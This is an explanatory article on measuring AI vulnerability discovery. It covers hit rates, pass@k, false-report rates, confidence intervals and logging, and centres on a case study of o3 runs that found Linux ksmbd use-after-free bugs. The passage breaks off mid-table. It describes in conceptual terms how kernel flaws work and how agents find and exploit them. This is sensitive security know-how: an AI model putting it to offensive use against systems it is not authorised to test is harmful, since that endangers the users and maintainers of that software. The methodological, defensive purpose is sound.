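# Repeated sampling, false-positive rates and cost per valid bug in AI vulnerability discovery

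## Background: what is counted when an AI system searches for bugs

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of large language models to search software for security flaws. Older automatic tools include static analyzers, which check source code against fixed rules, and fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and wait for a crash. A language model can also compare code with its comments, the protocol it implements and the libraries it calls, so it finds flaws that the older tools miss. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, credits AI tools with two to three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months.

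The method works, but its results are hard to compare. A model gives different answers each time it runs, mixes right answers with wrong ones, and costs money whether or not it finds anything. "The model found five vulnerabilities" could refer to proven flaws or guesses, and to one attempt or a thousand.

### Vulnerabilities and CVE numbers

A bug is any defect in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in code that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that the attacker reads secret data, alters data or takes the service down.

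Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, use a crash to illustrate the boundary between a bug and a vulnerability. The crash is a denial-of-service vulnerability if an attacker can cause it by sending input, but just a bug if only a malformed internal configuration file can cause it. The faulty line of code may be the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to know who can reach it, and careful reviewers sometimes disagree.

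The CVE Program defines a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number as a unique public identifier for one specific vulnerability. The number of CVEs an AI system accumulates is a poor measure of how well it finds bugs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's assignment team gives a number to any bug fix it identifies as potentially security-related, normally after the fix is out, because almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable. A kernel CVE is therefore weak evidence that a flaw was serious. CVE numbers also don't match findings one to one. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and one finding there, in the communications library open62541, has two CVE numbers. For other findings, maintainers shipped a fix without publishing an advisory.

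### The model, the harness and the run

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, many thousands of times for a long answer. Providers usually charge by the token, so longer searches cost more.

A model cannot open a file or run a test without a harness, which is everything around the model: the prompts, the choice of code to show, the tools, the retries, the filters and the checks. Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, an open-source harness. Its first stage picks out suspicious files by matching patterns in the text. An agent (a model that calls tools in a loop) then investigates those files and, in a separate session, re-examines each of its findings. Changing any of these stages can change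 the results even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent to find bugs in a target, from a fresh start. Anthropic's guide calls this a trial. Two runs on the same code rarely find exactly the same bugs. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twice on the same version of a production codebase. The first run produced 91 confirmed security flaws and the second produced 82, but only 62 appeared in both.

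Much of this variation is deliberate. The serving software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 10 percent is chosen about one time in ten. Users can often set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most likely token every time. Even with this setting, answers still differ in practice.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model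 assigns to tokens. When two tokens are almost tied, a slight change is enough to swap their ranking, and the rest of the output then continues from different text.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent when only the hardware and batch size changed, even though the model always chose the most likely token. In a bug search, one different word early on may change which function the agent opens next, and therefore whether it ever reads the faulty code.

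### From a claim to a fix

A report is one claim by the system that a specific vulnerability exists. For example, a model examining a file server might report that one function releases a block of memory while another still holds its address. If an attacker can fill that block with chosen data before the second function uses it, the attacker may be able to take over the server. Programmers call this flaw a use-after-free.

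The report at this point is only a paragraph of text. Somebody has to compare it with the other reports, because a second run may have described the same flaw but attributed it to a different function, with a different title and line number. Deduplication groups reports by root cause, the underlying defect that a single fix would remove.

The next step is reproduction, in which a person or an agent writes an input that makes the server misbehave as the report describes. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* asks reporters for the affected versions, a description, a reproducer and any special conditions, and it does not treat an issue that nobody can reproduce as a security bug. A reviewer must also judge how serious the flaw is and whether an attacker could reach it on a real system. All of this checking, deduplicating and ranking is called triage.

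A report that survives goes privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the code. They may accept it, reject it, or reply that they already know about the bug, which has become common. A newer version of Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers keep reporting the same ones at once, often on the same day. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complaining in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on the security mailing list. If the maintainers accept the report, they write and release a fix, and the bug may get a CVE number.

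People use the word "found" for every one of these stages. Anthropic's dashboard gives an idea of how far apart they can be:

| Stage | Findings as of November 2, 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

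A news report could give either 37,966 or 629 from this table as the number of vulnerabilities found. Not every row is a subset of the one above it, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check. In an earlier update on the project, Anthropic attributed the steep fall between stages to the human effort that verification and repair require. Most candidates are still waiting for review, so the drop from the top row to the bottom does not measure error.

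The confirmed row is 94.2 percent of the findings reviewed, but the firms count a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reported findings was lower in November than in October after the company discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings.

In May 2026, curl's developers received an analysis of their code that someone had produced with Mythos, an Anthropic model. It listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities, and according to its method note, every candidate had been checked a second time against the source code. After some hours of review, curl's security team concluded that three were false alarms about behavior already described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The analysis also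 described about twenty bugs in all, with few false alarms among them, so its results look much better if bugs of every kind are counted.

A valid bug is a distinct root cause that a stated judge or test has confirmed as a real vulnerability. The judge or test must be stated because a count of bugs confirmed by the model measures something different from a count confirmed by the maintainer.

### Deciding whether a report is right

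An oracle is a test that decides whether a report is right. For memory errors, a common choice is AddressSanitizer, a detector that comes with the Clang compiler. Clang's *AddressSanitizer* describes two parts, a compiler component that inserts extra checks into the program and a library that does the checking while the program runs. The program typically runs at half its normal speed. To test the invented report above, a researcher builds the file server with these checks and sends it the input that should trigger the flaw. If the server touches the released memory, the detector stops it and identifies a use-after-free. This is much better evidence than a second opinion from a model. However, if the detector reports nothing, the flaw may still exist, because the input may have been wrong. If it does report a memory error, that doesn't prove an attacker could cause the error on a real system.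 The detector also can't find flaws that corrupt no memory, such as a missing password check.

Oracles therefore differ in strength, and Galea Curmi and Wilde grade their evidence on six levels:

- T0: the model's unverified report.
- T1: the model keeps the report after re-reading the source code.
- T2: a different model reviews the report and does not refute it.
- T3: a working demonstration reproduces the problem on a local copy.
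- T4: the same demonstration works on the vulnerable code and fails on the patched code.
- T5: the maintainer or a CVE record confirms the flaw.

The five "confirmed" curl findings had reached roughly T1 when the security team received them. T4 guards against a demonstration that crashes the program for an unrelated reason, but it requires a patch, which a newly discovered bug does not yet have.

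### Precision, recall and the missing true negatives

Suppose a researcher plants 20 vulnerabilities in a program and is sure that it contains no others. An AI system searches the program, and 15 reports remain after deduplication. Checking shows that 6 are right and 9 are wrong.

| | Vulnerability present | No vulnerability present |
|---|---|---|
| System reports one | 6 true positives | 9 false positives |
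| System reports nothing | 14 false negatives | ? true negatives |

Precision is the share of reports that are valid (6 of 15, or 40 percent). The false-report rate is the share that are not valid, which is one minus precision (9 of 15, or 60 percent). Recall is the share of existing bugs that the system found (6 of 20, or 30 percent).

Precision and recall can differ widely. The security company Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports precision of 71.4 percent and recall of 12.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working from a prompt, without Semgrep's own harness. Semgrep sells a competing product, so the comparison is not neutral. Most of what the model reported was real, but it missed most of the bugs present, which someone reading only its reports would not have seen.

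The question mark in the table causes the most confusion. In statistics, the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that a test wrongly flags, or false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. In a medical test the harmless cases are the healthy patients, but a program has no obvious equivalent to count. The rate therefore depends on the unit the researcher chooses. Suppose the 20 planted vulnerabilities are in 20 different files out of 60, and the 9 wrong reports concern 9 of the 40 clean files. The false-positive rate is then 9 in 40, or 22.5 percent. If the researcher counts functions instead, and 480 of the program's 500 functions are clean, the same 9 reports give a rate of 1.9 percent. Counting lines of code would bring it close to zero.

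Some benchmarks ask about one function at a time, with a known answer for each, so a true false-positive rate can be calculated. In a live codebase nobody knows how many places are harmless, which is the reason Galea Curmi and Wilde give for publishing a false-report rate instead. They also count a report as not valid if their checks could not settle it, so doubtful cases don't inflate the system's results. Many writers say "false-positive rate" when they mean the share of reports that were wrong, so the denominator of a published percentage is worth checking.

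Recall is similarly difficult to measure, because it depends on the number of bugs the system missed. Semgrep measures it on repositories where its own researchers have already identified the bugs. For a live codebase, evaluators can usually report only the share of known bugs that the system found, and that share falls whenever someone discovers another bug it missed.

### One known bug, or any bug

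In a known-bug test, the researcher already knows of a flaw and checks whether the system finds it. Sean Heelan's 2025 experiment with OpenAI's o3 model on the Linux kernel used this design. Because each run either succeeds or fails, the results can be summarized as a hit rate, the share of runs that find the bug, and as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

In an open-ended search, an AI system looks for any vulnerability in a codebase. A run may return no reports or two hundred, and no single event counts as success. The researcher has to count distinct valid bugs and wrong reports, and cannot know how many bugs remain.

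Galea Curmi and Wilde used the same harness for both tasks. In the known-bug test, they took 21 files from CyberGym, a benchmark built from real flaws in C and C++ projects, and GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 14. In the open-ended search of the production codebase, it found the 91 and 82 flaws mentioned earlier. Neither result can be converted into the other, because the known-bug test has a maximum of 21 flaws while the open-ended search has no known maximum.

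The known-bug test was also easier in one respect, because the researchers gave the model the file that contained the flaw, whereas a model searching a large codebase has to work out where to look. CyberGym's flaws are public and have patches, so a model's training data may include them, but the flaws in the production codebase were not public when the researchers scanned it.

The same run can fail a known-bug test but succeed as an open-ended search if it misses the target and reports a different, genuine vulnerability. A run that finds the target but also makes ten wrong reports passes the known-bug test, although somebody still has to read all eleven reports.

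## Recording repeated runs: the o3 search of Linux kernel code

Sean Heelan's experiment began as a test on known bugs and found a previously unknown one, so it raises the record-keeping problems of both kinds of search. In spring 2025 Heelan, a security researcher, was auditing ksmbd, a server inside the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, he used the flaws he had already found in ksmbd as a quick benchmark. He described the results on May 22 in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*.

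The harness was very simple. Each run was a single request containing instructions and source code. o3 had no tools and replied with text.

### Choosing the bug and the code

The benchmark bug, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free in the part of ksmbd that logs users in with Kerberos, a network authentication system. If a client with a valid session asks to log in again, the server frees the memory that holds the user's details. The code seems to rely on the next step either filling in new details or leaving the old ones alone. Heelan found cases in which neither happens and the server reads the freed memory.

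Heelan thought the bug was hard enough to be interesting but not extremely hard. To find it, a model has to work out how a session becomes valid, identify paths through the login code that never replace the freed object, and identify code elsewhere that may still use that object. But Heelan could explain it all to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform as the engine of an automatic bug finder, so he chose the code to show it using a rule that a program could follow. ksmbd has a separate function, called a handler, for each SMB command. Heelan took the handler for the "session setup" command and the functions it calls, to a call depth of three. He added the code that receives a request, picks the handler and closes the connection, because without it the model would have to guess how the data had been set up and would make more wrong reports. This came to about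 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

A program could apply the same rule to any handler, but Heelan chose a depth of three because it was the smallest depth that included all the code needed to understand this bug. A tool searching for unknown bugs would have to pick a depth without that knowledge.

The prompt asked only for use-after-free bugs and briefly described ksmbd and the attacks it faces. In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan told the model to trace each path from the entry point to the flaw, check every condition along the way, and report nothing rather than a hypothetical bug. He had no idea whether these instructions helped, and compared writing them to "saying a prayer". He didn't test other wordings, so nobody can tell how many of o3's "no bug" answers came from the instruction to be cautious and how many from missing the flaw.

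The prompt also tells the model to ask for any missing definitions it needs. Nobody can answer within a single request, and none of Heelan's published categories covers a run that ended with a question.

### One hundred runs on the known bug

Heelan's script sent the request 100 times and saved the answers. He reported these counts:

| Outcome | Count |
|---|---:|
| o3 found the Kerberos bug | 8 |
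| o3 concluded that there was no bug | 66 |
| False positives | 28 |
| Sum | 102 |

The sum is two more than the number of runs, probably because the rows count different things. Heelan describes the first two figures as runs and the third as "reports", and one run can produce more than one report. After the 8 hits and 66 "no bug" answers, 26 runs remain, and two of those could have contained two false reports each. Alternatively, two of the successful runs could have included a false report alongside the right one. The discrepancy could also be a counting mistake. The hit rate is still 8 percent unless the 8 itself is wrong.

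The o3 model missed the Kerberos bug in 92 of the 100 runs. Heelan applies the term "false negatives" only to the 66 runs that answered "no bug", but the runs that reported a nonexistent flaw instead also missed it.

Heelan ran the same test on two older Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. He concluded that o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark, a ratio based on eleven successes across the two models.

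The settings may not have been equal either. Heelan noticed that Sonnet 3.7's reports read like a work log, while o3's read like finished bug reports. A commenter in the *Hacker News* discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* suggested that Heelan had run Claude without its thinking mode, which lets the model reason before it answers. Readers can't check this guess because the command Heelan printed lists only the prompt files, with no model version or reasoning setting.

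### The larger test and the new bug

In the second experiment, Heelan gave o3 the code for all the command handlers at once. If that worked, a bug-finding tool could give the model whole files instead of one handler at a time. The input grew to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, and he again did 100 runs.

o3 found the Kerberos bug in just one of them. While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. This was the bug that became CVE-2025-37899.

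An SMB client can attach two connections to the same session, and both then use the same stored record of who the user is. When one connection logs off, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish, but not the other's, before freeing the record. A request still running on the other connection can therefore use the record after it has been freed, which may crash the kernel or corrupt its data. NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* gives the same cause. Finding the flaw requires thinking about two things happening at the same time, and Heelan knew of no earlier public account of a language model finding a flaw of this kind. Heelan fixed it in a kernel patch dated April 25, *ksmbd* (2025), by deleting four lines.

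The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's proposed fix for the Kerberos bug, which was to clear the pointer to the user record right after freeing it. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record in the short gap between the two steps. The remaining gap in the Kerberos code has its own CVE entry, OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025).

Heelan went back to the saved output of the first experiment. Some of o3's reports had proposed the same inadequate fix, but others had explained why it wouldn't work. A spreadsheet that recorded only "hit" or "miss" would not have shown this difference. But because so many of the reports were wrong, Heelan doubted that he would have read every one carefully enough to notice it the first time.

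### How often o3 found the new bug

People often misreport this number. In a blog post with the same title as Heelan's, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Willison wrote that o3 found the new bug in "just 1 out of the 100 runs". A Telegram message in a database kept by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response center, gives a rate of about 1 in 50 runs.

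Heelan gave neither figure for the new bug. His 1 in 100 is the hit rate for the Kerberos bug in the larger test. For the new one, he wrote only that he had found "a report" of it and that the signal-to-noise ratio was about 1:50 "in this case". He didn't define signal or noise, and several counts would fit:

- One report of the new bug among about 50 false reports. Willison's figure would then be right.
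- One report of the new bug and one of the Kerberos bug, making two correct answers in 100 runs.
- Two runs in 100 that found the new bug, as in the Telegram message.

The published account shows only that o3 found the new bug at least once in 100 runs. That isn't enough to calculate a hit rate for a new bug, which someone might need to estimate how many runs a search requires.

### What a run log should hold

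Heelan was writing a blog post about a surprising discovery, not a benchmark paper. He was open about its limits and published more than many people do. The copy of his repository in Shenlong's *CVE-2025-37899 PoC* has eight files: five prompt files (one of which contains the code for the first experiment), two sample reports and a short description. It has no output from the other runs and no input file for the second experiment, so an outsider can't explain the sum of 102 or count the hits on the new bug.

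Heelan deleted the original code file after the experiment and had to regenerate it for publication. He believed the new version was effectively identical but didn't repeat the runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character in a file changes. If he had logged one for the original, he could have checked whether the two files were identical.

A fuller log needs two linked lists, one with a row for each run and one with a row for each report. If run 41 describes the Kerberos bug correctly but also claims a second flaw that doesn't exist, the first list records the run as a hit, and the second has one row for the valid report and one for the false one. The run counts then always total 100, however many reports the runs produce.

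| What to log | What Heelan published about the o3 runs |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The name "o3" |
| Exact prompts and code | Files for the first test, with the code regenerated |
| Full output of every run | Two o3 reports, one on each bug |
| Outcome of every run | Totals for the first test; for the second, the single hit on the Kerberos bug |
| Tokens, cost and duration | Approximate input size |
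| Verdict on every report, and who or what reached it | The number of false positives in the first test |
| Root cause of every valid report | The two bugs |
| Time spent on triage | Nothing |

The missing cost and triage time matter most to someone deciding whether to copy the method. Input size accounts for only part of the cost, because providers also charge for a model's output, including its reasoning. A later section estimates the total cost, but triage time can't be estimated in the same way. Heelan read the output of at least 200 o3 runs, and he already knew ksmbd well. Someone new to the code might have needed far longer, or might have dismissed the report of the new bug as another false alarm.

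Heelan kept much better records of a later experiment on a different task, described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. In January 2026, he had agents write working attacks on a small JavaScript interpreter. He published the code, a detailed write-up and the agents' raw data, and he reported giving each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each (about $30 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5). On the hardest task, the successful run cost about $50, but he had four agents working in parallel and put the true cost closer to $150, so a log of successes alone would have left out about two-thirds of the spending.

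The 8 percent figure covers only one of several bugs that Heelan had found in ksmbd. o3 may have done much better or much worse on the others, and no log of these runs could show which. Heelan promised a later post on how o3 did on all of them, but by June 2026 the only newer post on Heelan's website was the one about the JavaScript interpreter.

### How much of the work was Heelan's

One objection to the experiment is that a human did much of the searching. Heelan picked the server, the type of bug and, in the first test, the handler that contained the flaw. One reader commented under his post that Heelan, rather than o3, had discovered the new bug, by going through the output of a test designed around a different bug. The reader wasn't surprised that the two bugs were so alike.

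The second experiment partly addresses this. Heelan no longer chose the handler, and o3 still found the Kerberos bug once, along with a new bug. But the hit rate on the Kerberos bug fell from 8 percent to 1 percent, which suggests that choosing the code had helped o3 considerably. He was also still asking for use-after-free bugs in a server where he had already found some. The experiment is good evidence that o3 could recognize a difficult flaw when given the right few thousand lines, but it provides little evidence about whether o3 could have found those lines in the whole kernel.

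Heelan replied to the reader that if you have a way to verify results, "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense", because you can filter it out. He suggested thinking of a language model as something like a fuzzer, which is worth running even though most of its output is useless.

I find no fault in that as a principle, but in May 2025 the verifier was Heelan himself.

In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter noted that Heelan's familiarity with the code made him unusually good at telling signal from noise. Another proposed replacing his judgment with KASAN, the kernel's counterpart to AddressSanitizer. An agent would keep sending inputs to an unmodified copy of ksmbd until KASAN caught a memory error. This would suit both of Heelan's bugs, although the new one depends on the timing of two connections, so a correct report could fail its first few tests. A third commenter expected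 such tests to be expensive. A verifier can also only reject bad reports, so it would not recover the Kerberos bug in the 92 runs where o3 never mentioned it.

### Reruns on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with Heelan's own prompts on a newer model. The closest is noperator's tool, Slice. Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking site, dates its announcement to August 20, 2025. noperator tried to find the Kerberos bug again with OpenAI's GPT-5, this time starting from all of ksmbd's code, about 26,400 lines in 58 files.

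Slice narrows the search before the main model sees anything:

1. CodeQL, a static analyzer that runs user-written queries over source code, looks for possible use-after-free bugs. Its standard queries missed the bug, so noperator wrote a much looser one, which returned 1,722 candidates.
2. A limit of three on the call depth, the same as Heelan's, cuts these to 217.
3. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, checks whether each use can really follow the free and whether both involve the same object. In the run that noperator shows in detail, 9 candidates survived.
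4. GPT-5 examines the survivors more closely. It kept one, the Kerberos bug.

Slice found the bug in all 10 runs that noperator counted, at an average cost of $3.35. One run also returned a second report, which noperator had not yet reviewed.

The rise from 8 in 100 runs to 10 in 10 can't be attributed to the model alone, because the harness changed as well. o3 had to spot the flaw in thousands of lines of code, whereas GPT-5 had to judge a handful of suspicious pairs that other software had already picked out. noperator also knew which bug the query had to catch and could confirm that it was among the candidates. The runs differ in size too. Each of Heelan's was a single request, while Slice's average about 226, so its ten runs took more than 2,200 requests. Running o3 inside Slice, or GPT-5 on Heelan's prompts, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

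noperator's log is a good model for others. For each stage it gives the number of requests, the tokens read and written, and the cost. An average run read about 424,000 tokens and wrote about 508,000, most of them reasoning, which shows how much of a bill can be missing when a researcher publishes only the input size.

Later searches have found more bugs in ksmbd without repeating Heelan's test. InfoQ (2026) reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find five confirmed kernel vulnerabilities in components that include ksmbd. In May 2026, *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* described a team of agents that had found more than twenty CVEs in a few months. Two were flaws in ksmbd that let an attacker write outside the intended memory without logging in. These results suggest that AI systems have become better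 at searching the kernel, but they don't include a hit rate to compare with o3's 8 percent.

A rerun on the same bug would also be harder to interpret now because the Kerberos bug, like CyberGym's flaws, may be in a newer model's training data. Its fix and o3's sample report have been public since May 2025. A flaw disclosed after the model's training data ends would be a fairer target.

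## Estimating a hit rate and pass@k

The o3 model found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs. Someone copying the method probably has the budget for a different number of runs, perhaps 10 or 500, and needs to know pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs finds a bug of similar difficulty.

### The formula for independent runs

Suppose each run finds the bug with probability p, whatever happens in the other runs. One run misses with probability 1 − p, two runs both miss with probability (1 − p)², and k runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one run succeeds, so:

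pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a hit rate of 8 percent, ten runs all miss with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 percent, so pass@10 is about 57 percent. Multiplying 8 percent by ten would give 80 percent, which is too high because it counts a set of ten runs twice when two of them hit.

The formula also gives the number of runs needed for a chosen level of confidence. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, (1 − p)^k has to fall to 0.1, so k = log(0.1) / log(1 − p). That is 28 runs at a hit rate of 8 percent and 230 runs at 1 percent, o3's hit rate in Heelan's larger test. A hundred runs at 1 percent have only a 63 percent chance of at least one hit.

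### Estimating pass@k from finished runs

The formula takes the true hit rate, but 8 in 100 is only an estimate of it. Using this estimate makes the calculated pass@k slightly too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gives an estimator without this bias.

Suppose a researcher has made n runs and c of them succeeded. If someone now picks k of those runs at random, how often does the selection include a success? There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) ways to choose them entirely from the failures. The estimate is therefore:

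pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 8 hits in 100 runs and k = 10, the chance that 10 runs drawn from the 100 are all failures is 92/100 × 91/99 × … × 83/91, or about 42 percent. The estimate of pass@10 is therefore 58 percent, compared with 57 percent from the simple formula.

The two methods give different results when k is close to n. Heelan's larger test had one hit in 100 runs. A sample of all 100 runs must include the hit, so the estimator puts pass@100 at 100 percent, while the simple formula gives 63 percent. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would average out to the true value if the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times, but any single estimate can still be far off. When k equals n, the estimator can return only 0 or 100 percent for a given bug, so a researcher should make many more runs than the k they plan to report. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem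 and reported k up to 100.

They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied. A setting that does worse in single runs may therefore be better for a search with many attempts.

### Confidence intervals for rare hits

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range produced by a method that contains the true rate in about 95 percent of experiments. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small counts. The last column converts both ends of each interval into pass@10.

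| Hits in 100 runs | 95% interval for the hit rate | Resulting range for pass@10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 34% to 80% |
| 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 10% to 59% |
| 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 2% to 43% |
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 31% |

With 8 hits, the difference between 57 and 58 percent hardly matters because the plausible range is 34 to 80 percent. With one hit, the plan for 230 runs is very uncertain. A 90 percent chance of success takes 42 runs if the true rate is at the top of its interval and about 1,300 if it is at the bottom. Clopper–Pearson, another standard method, gives a lower bound of 0.03 percent, which would mean about 9,000 runs.

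A model with zero hits may still be able to find the bug. At a true hit rate of 3 percent, all 100 runs would miss about 5 percent of the time, so rates much above 3 percent are hard to reconcile with the result. The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit at about 3/n after n runs without a hit. The table has 3.7 percent because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5 percent for error at each end, while the rule of three puts all 5 percent at the top. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the Kerberos bug in Heelan's test, but its hit rate could have been as high as the 3 percent he observed for Sonnet 3.7.

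The rule is an approximation that holds only for large n. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers only ten tasks, with three trials per configuration, because the runs were expensive. If an agent fails a task in all three trials, the exact upper limit on its success rate for that task is 63 percent.

Heelan's conclusion that o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this bug may be right, but his counts of 8 and 3 hits in 100 runs each don't establish any difference between the models. If the models were equally good and the 11 hits fell among the 200 runs by chance, a split at least this uneven would happen about 21 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21). If the true rates are 8 and 3 percent, a researcher would need between 300 and 400 runs of each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

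Other comparisons in the experiment have stronger statistical support. The p-value for o3's 8 hits against Sonnet 3.5's none is 0.007. The p-value is about 0.035 when comparing o3's 8 hits with one handler's code to its 1 hit with the code for all the handlers, which is fair evidence that the extra code made the bug harder to find.

Most security tests have far fewer runs. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) cites a survey in which earlier studies typically made between 1 and 10 runs per model. Erdem ran each of four models 100 times against the same deliberately vulnerable server, and the intervals still extend about ten percentage points either way for rates near 50 percent.

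Two runs per task is a common compromise. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents two attempts at each of 13 Android apps and counted an app as broken if either attempt worked. With a malicious app on the phone and no source code, the best agent broke 7 apps, one more than the runners-up, and the weakest broke 2. The interval for 7 in 13 runs from 29 to 77 percent, and for 2 in 13 from 4 to 42 percent, so even the best and weakest agents' intervals overlap.

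### Bayesian estimates

For one hit in 100 runs, the textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about −1 to 3 percent, even though a hit rate can't be negative. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this kind of interval only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for small tests and describes a Bayesian way to put error bars on pass@k.

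The researcher begins with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each hit rate is before any runs. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After 8 hits and 92 misses, the updated distribution has a mean of 8.8 percent and most of its weight between 4 and 15 percent. Applying the pass@k formula to every rate in that distribution gives a range of pass@10 values with an average of 59 percent.

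The prior changes the estimate little for common bugs but a lot for rare ones. After no hits in 100 runs, a uniform prior gives an average hit rate of about 1 percent. Someone who thinks a model will almost never find most bugs should start from a different prior, which would give a much lower figure.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, go further and recommend dropping pass@k for ranking models. They ran 11 models 80 times on each question in four sets of competition mathematics problems, then checked how many runs each method needed before its ranking settled. On one set, the Bayesian estimate needed about 27 runs on average and pass@k about 49. However, they based their reference ranking on average single-run accuracy across all 80 runs. pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so some of the disagreement is not a flaw in pass@k. A model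 that solves a few problems every time can beat a more erratic model on average accuracy but lose to it on pass@8.

Their rule for declaring a winner is more useful here. They advise against naming one while the intervals overlap, but also give a formula for the probability that a ranking is correct. Applied to Heelan's counts, the formula gives a probability of roughly 93 percent that o3 is better than Sonnet 3.7. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.21, because the two figures measure different things. It would be reasonable to choose o3 for a search tomorrow, but proving the difference would take more runs.

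### Several bugs with different hit rates

Everything so far concerns one bug. Averaging the hit rates of several bugs and then applying the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a test has ten bugs. A model finds one of them in 80 percent of runs and never finds the other nine, so its average hit rate is 8 percent. With that average, the formula gives a pass@10 of 57 percent. But ten runs will almost certainly find the first bug and never find the others, so the mean pass@10 is 10 percent. The correct order is to calculate pass@k for each bug and then average the results. Averaging first always overstates the result when hit rates differ, because extra runs add little for bugs the model finds easily and nothing for bugs it cannot find.

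Real results can look much like this. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, repeating each experiment five times and reporting success with one attempt and with five. In the zero-day setting, the agent had to find a weakness itself, while in the one-day setting it received a description of the flaw. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original zero-day results as 8.0 percent with one attempt and 10.0 percent with five. These figures imply 16 successes in 200 attempts, all on the same four vulnerabilities, which the agent exploited about 80 percent of the time. Applying the simple formula to the 8 percent average would have predicted 34 percent after five attempts.

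CVE-Bench gives two different success rates for the one-day setting. Its introduction gives up to 13 percent with five attempts, but its results section gives 25 percent, with 13 percent for zero-day. *CyberEvolver* gives 12.5 percent for one-day, which agrees with the introduction. These results are also old and come from agents running GPT-4o. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90 percent on the same version of the benchmark, whose grading later needed corrections.

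In a larger example, *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the patch for a known Linux kernel vulnerability and asked it to write a program that triggers the flaw in the unpatched kernel. This is reproduction, which is easier than discovery because the patch shows where the flaw is. The study ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max twice on each of 100 vulnerabilities from KernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for working attacks on the kernel.

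| Result for 100 kernel vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reproduced in the first run | 56 |
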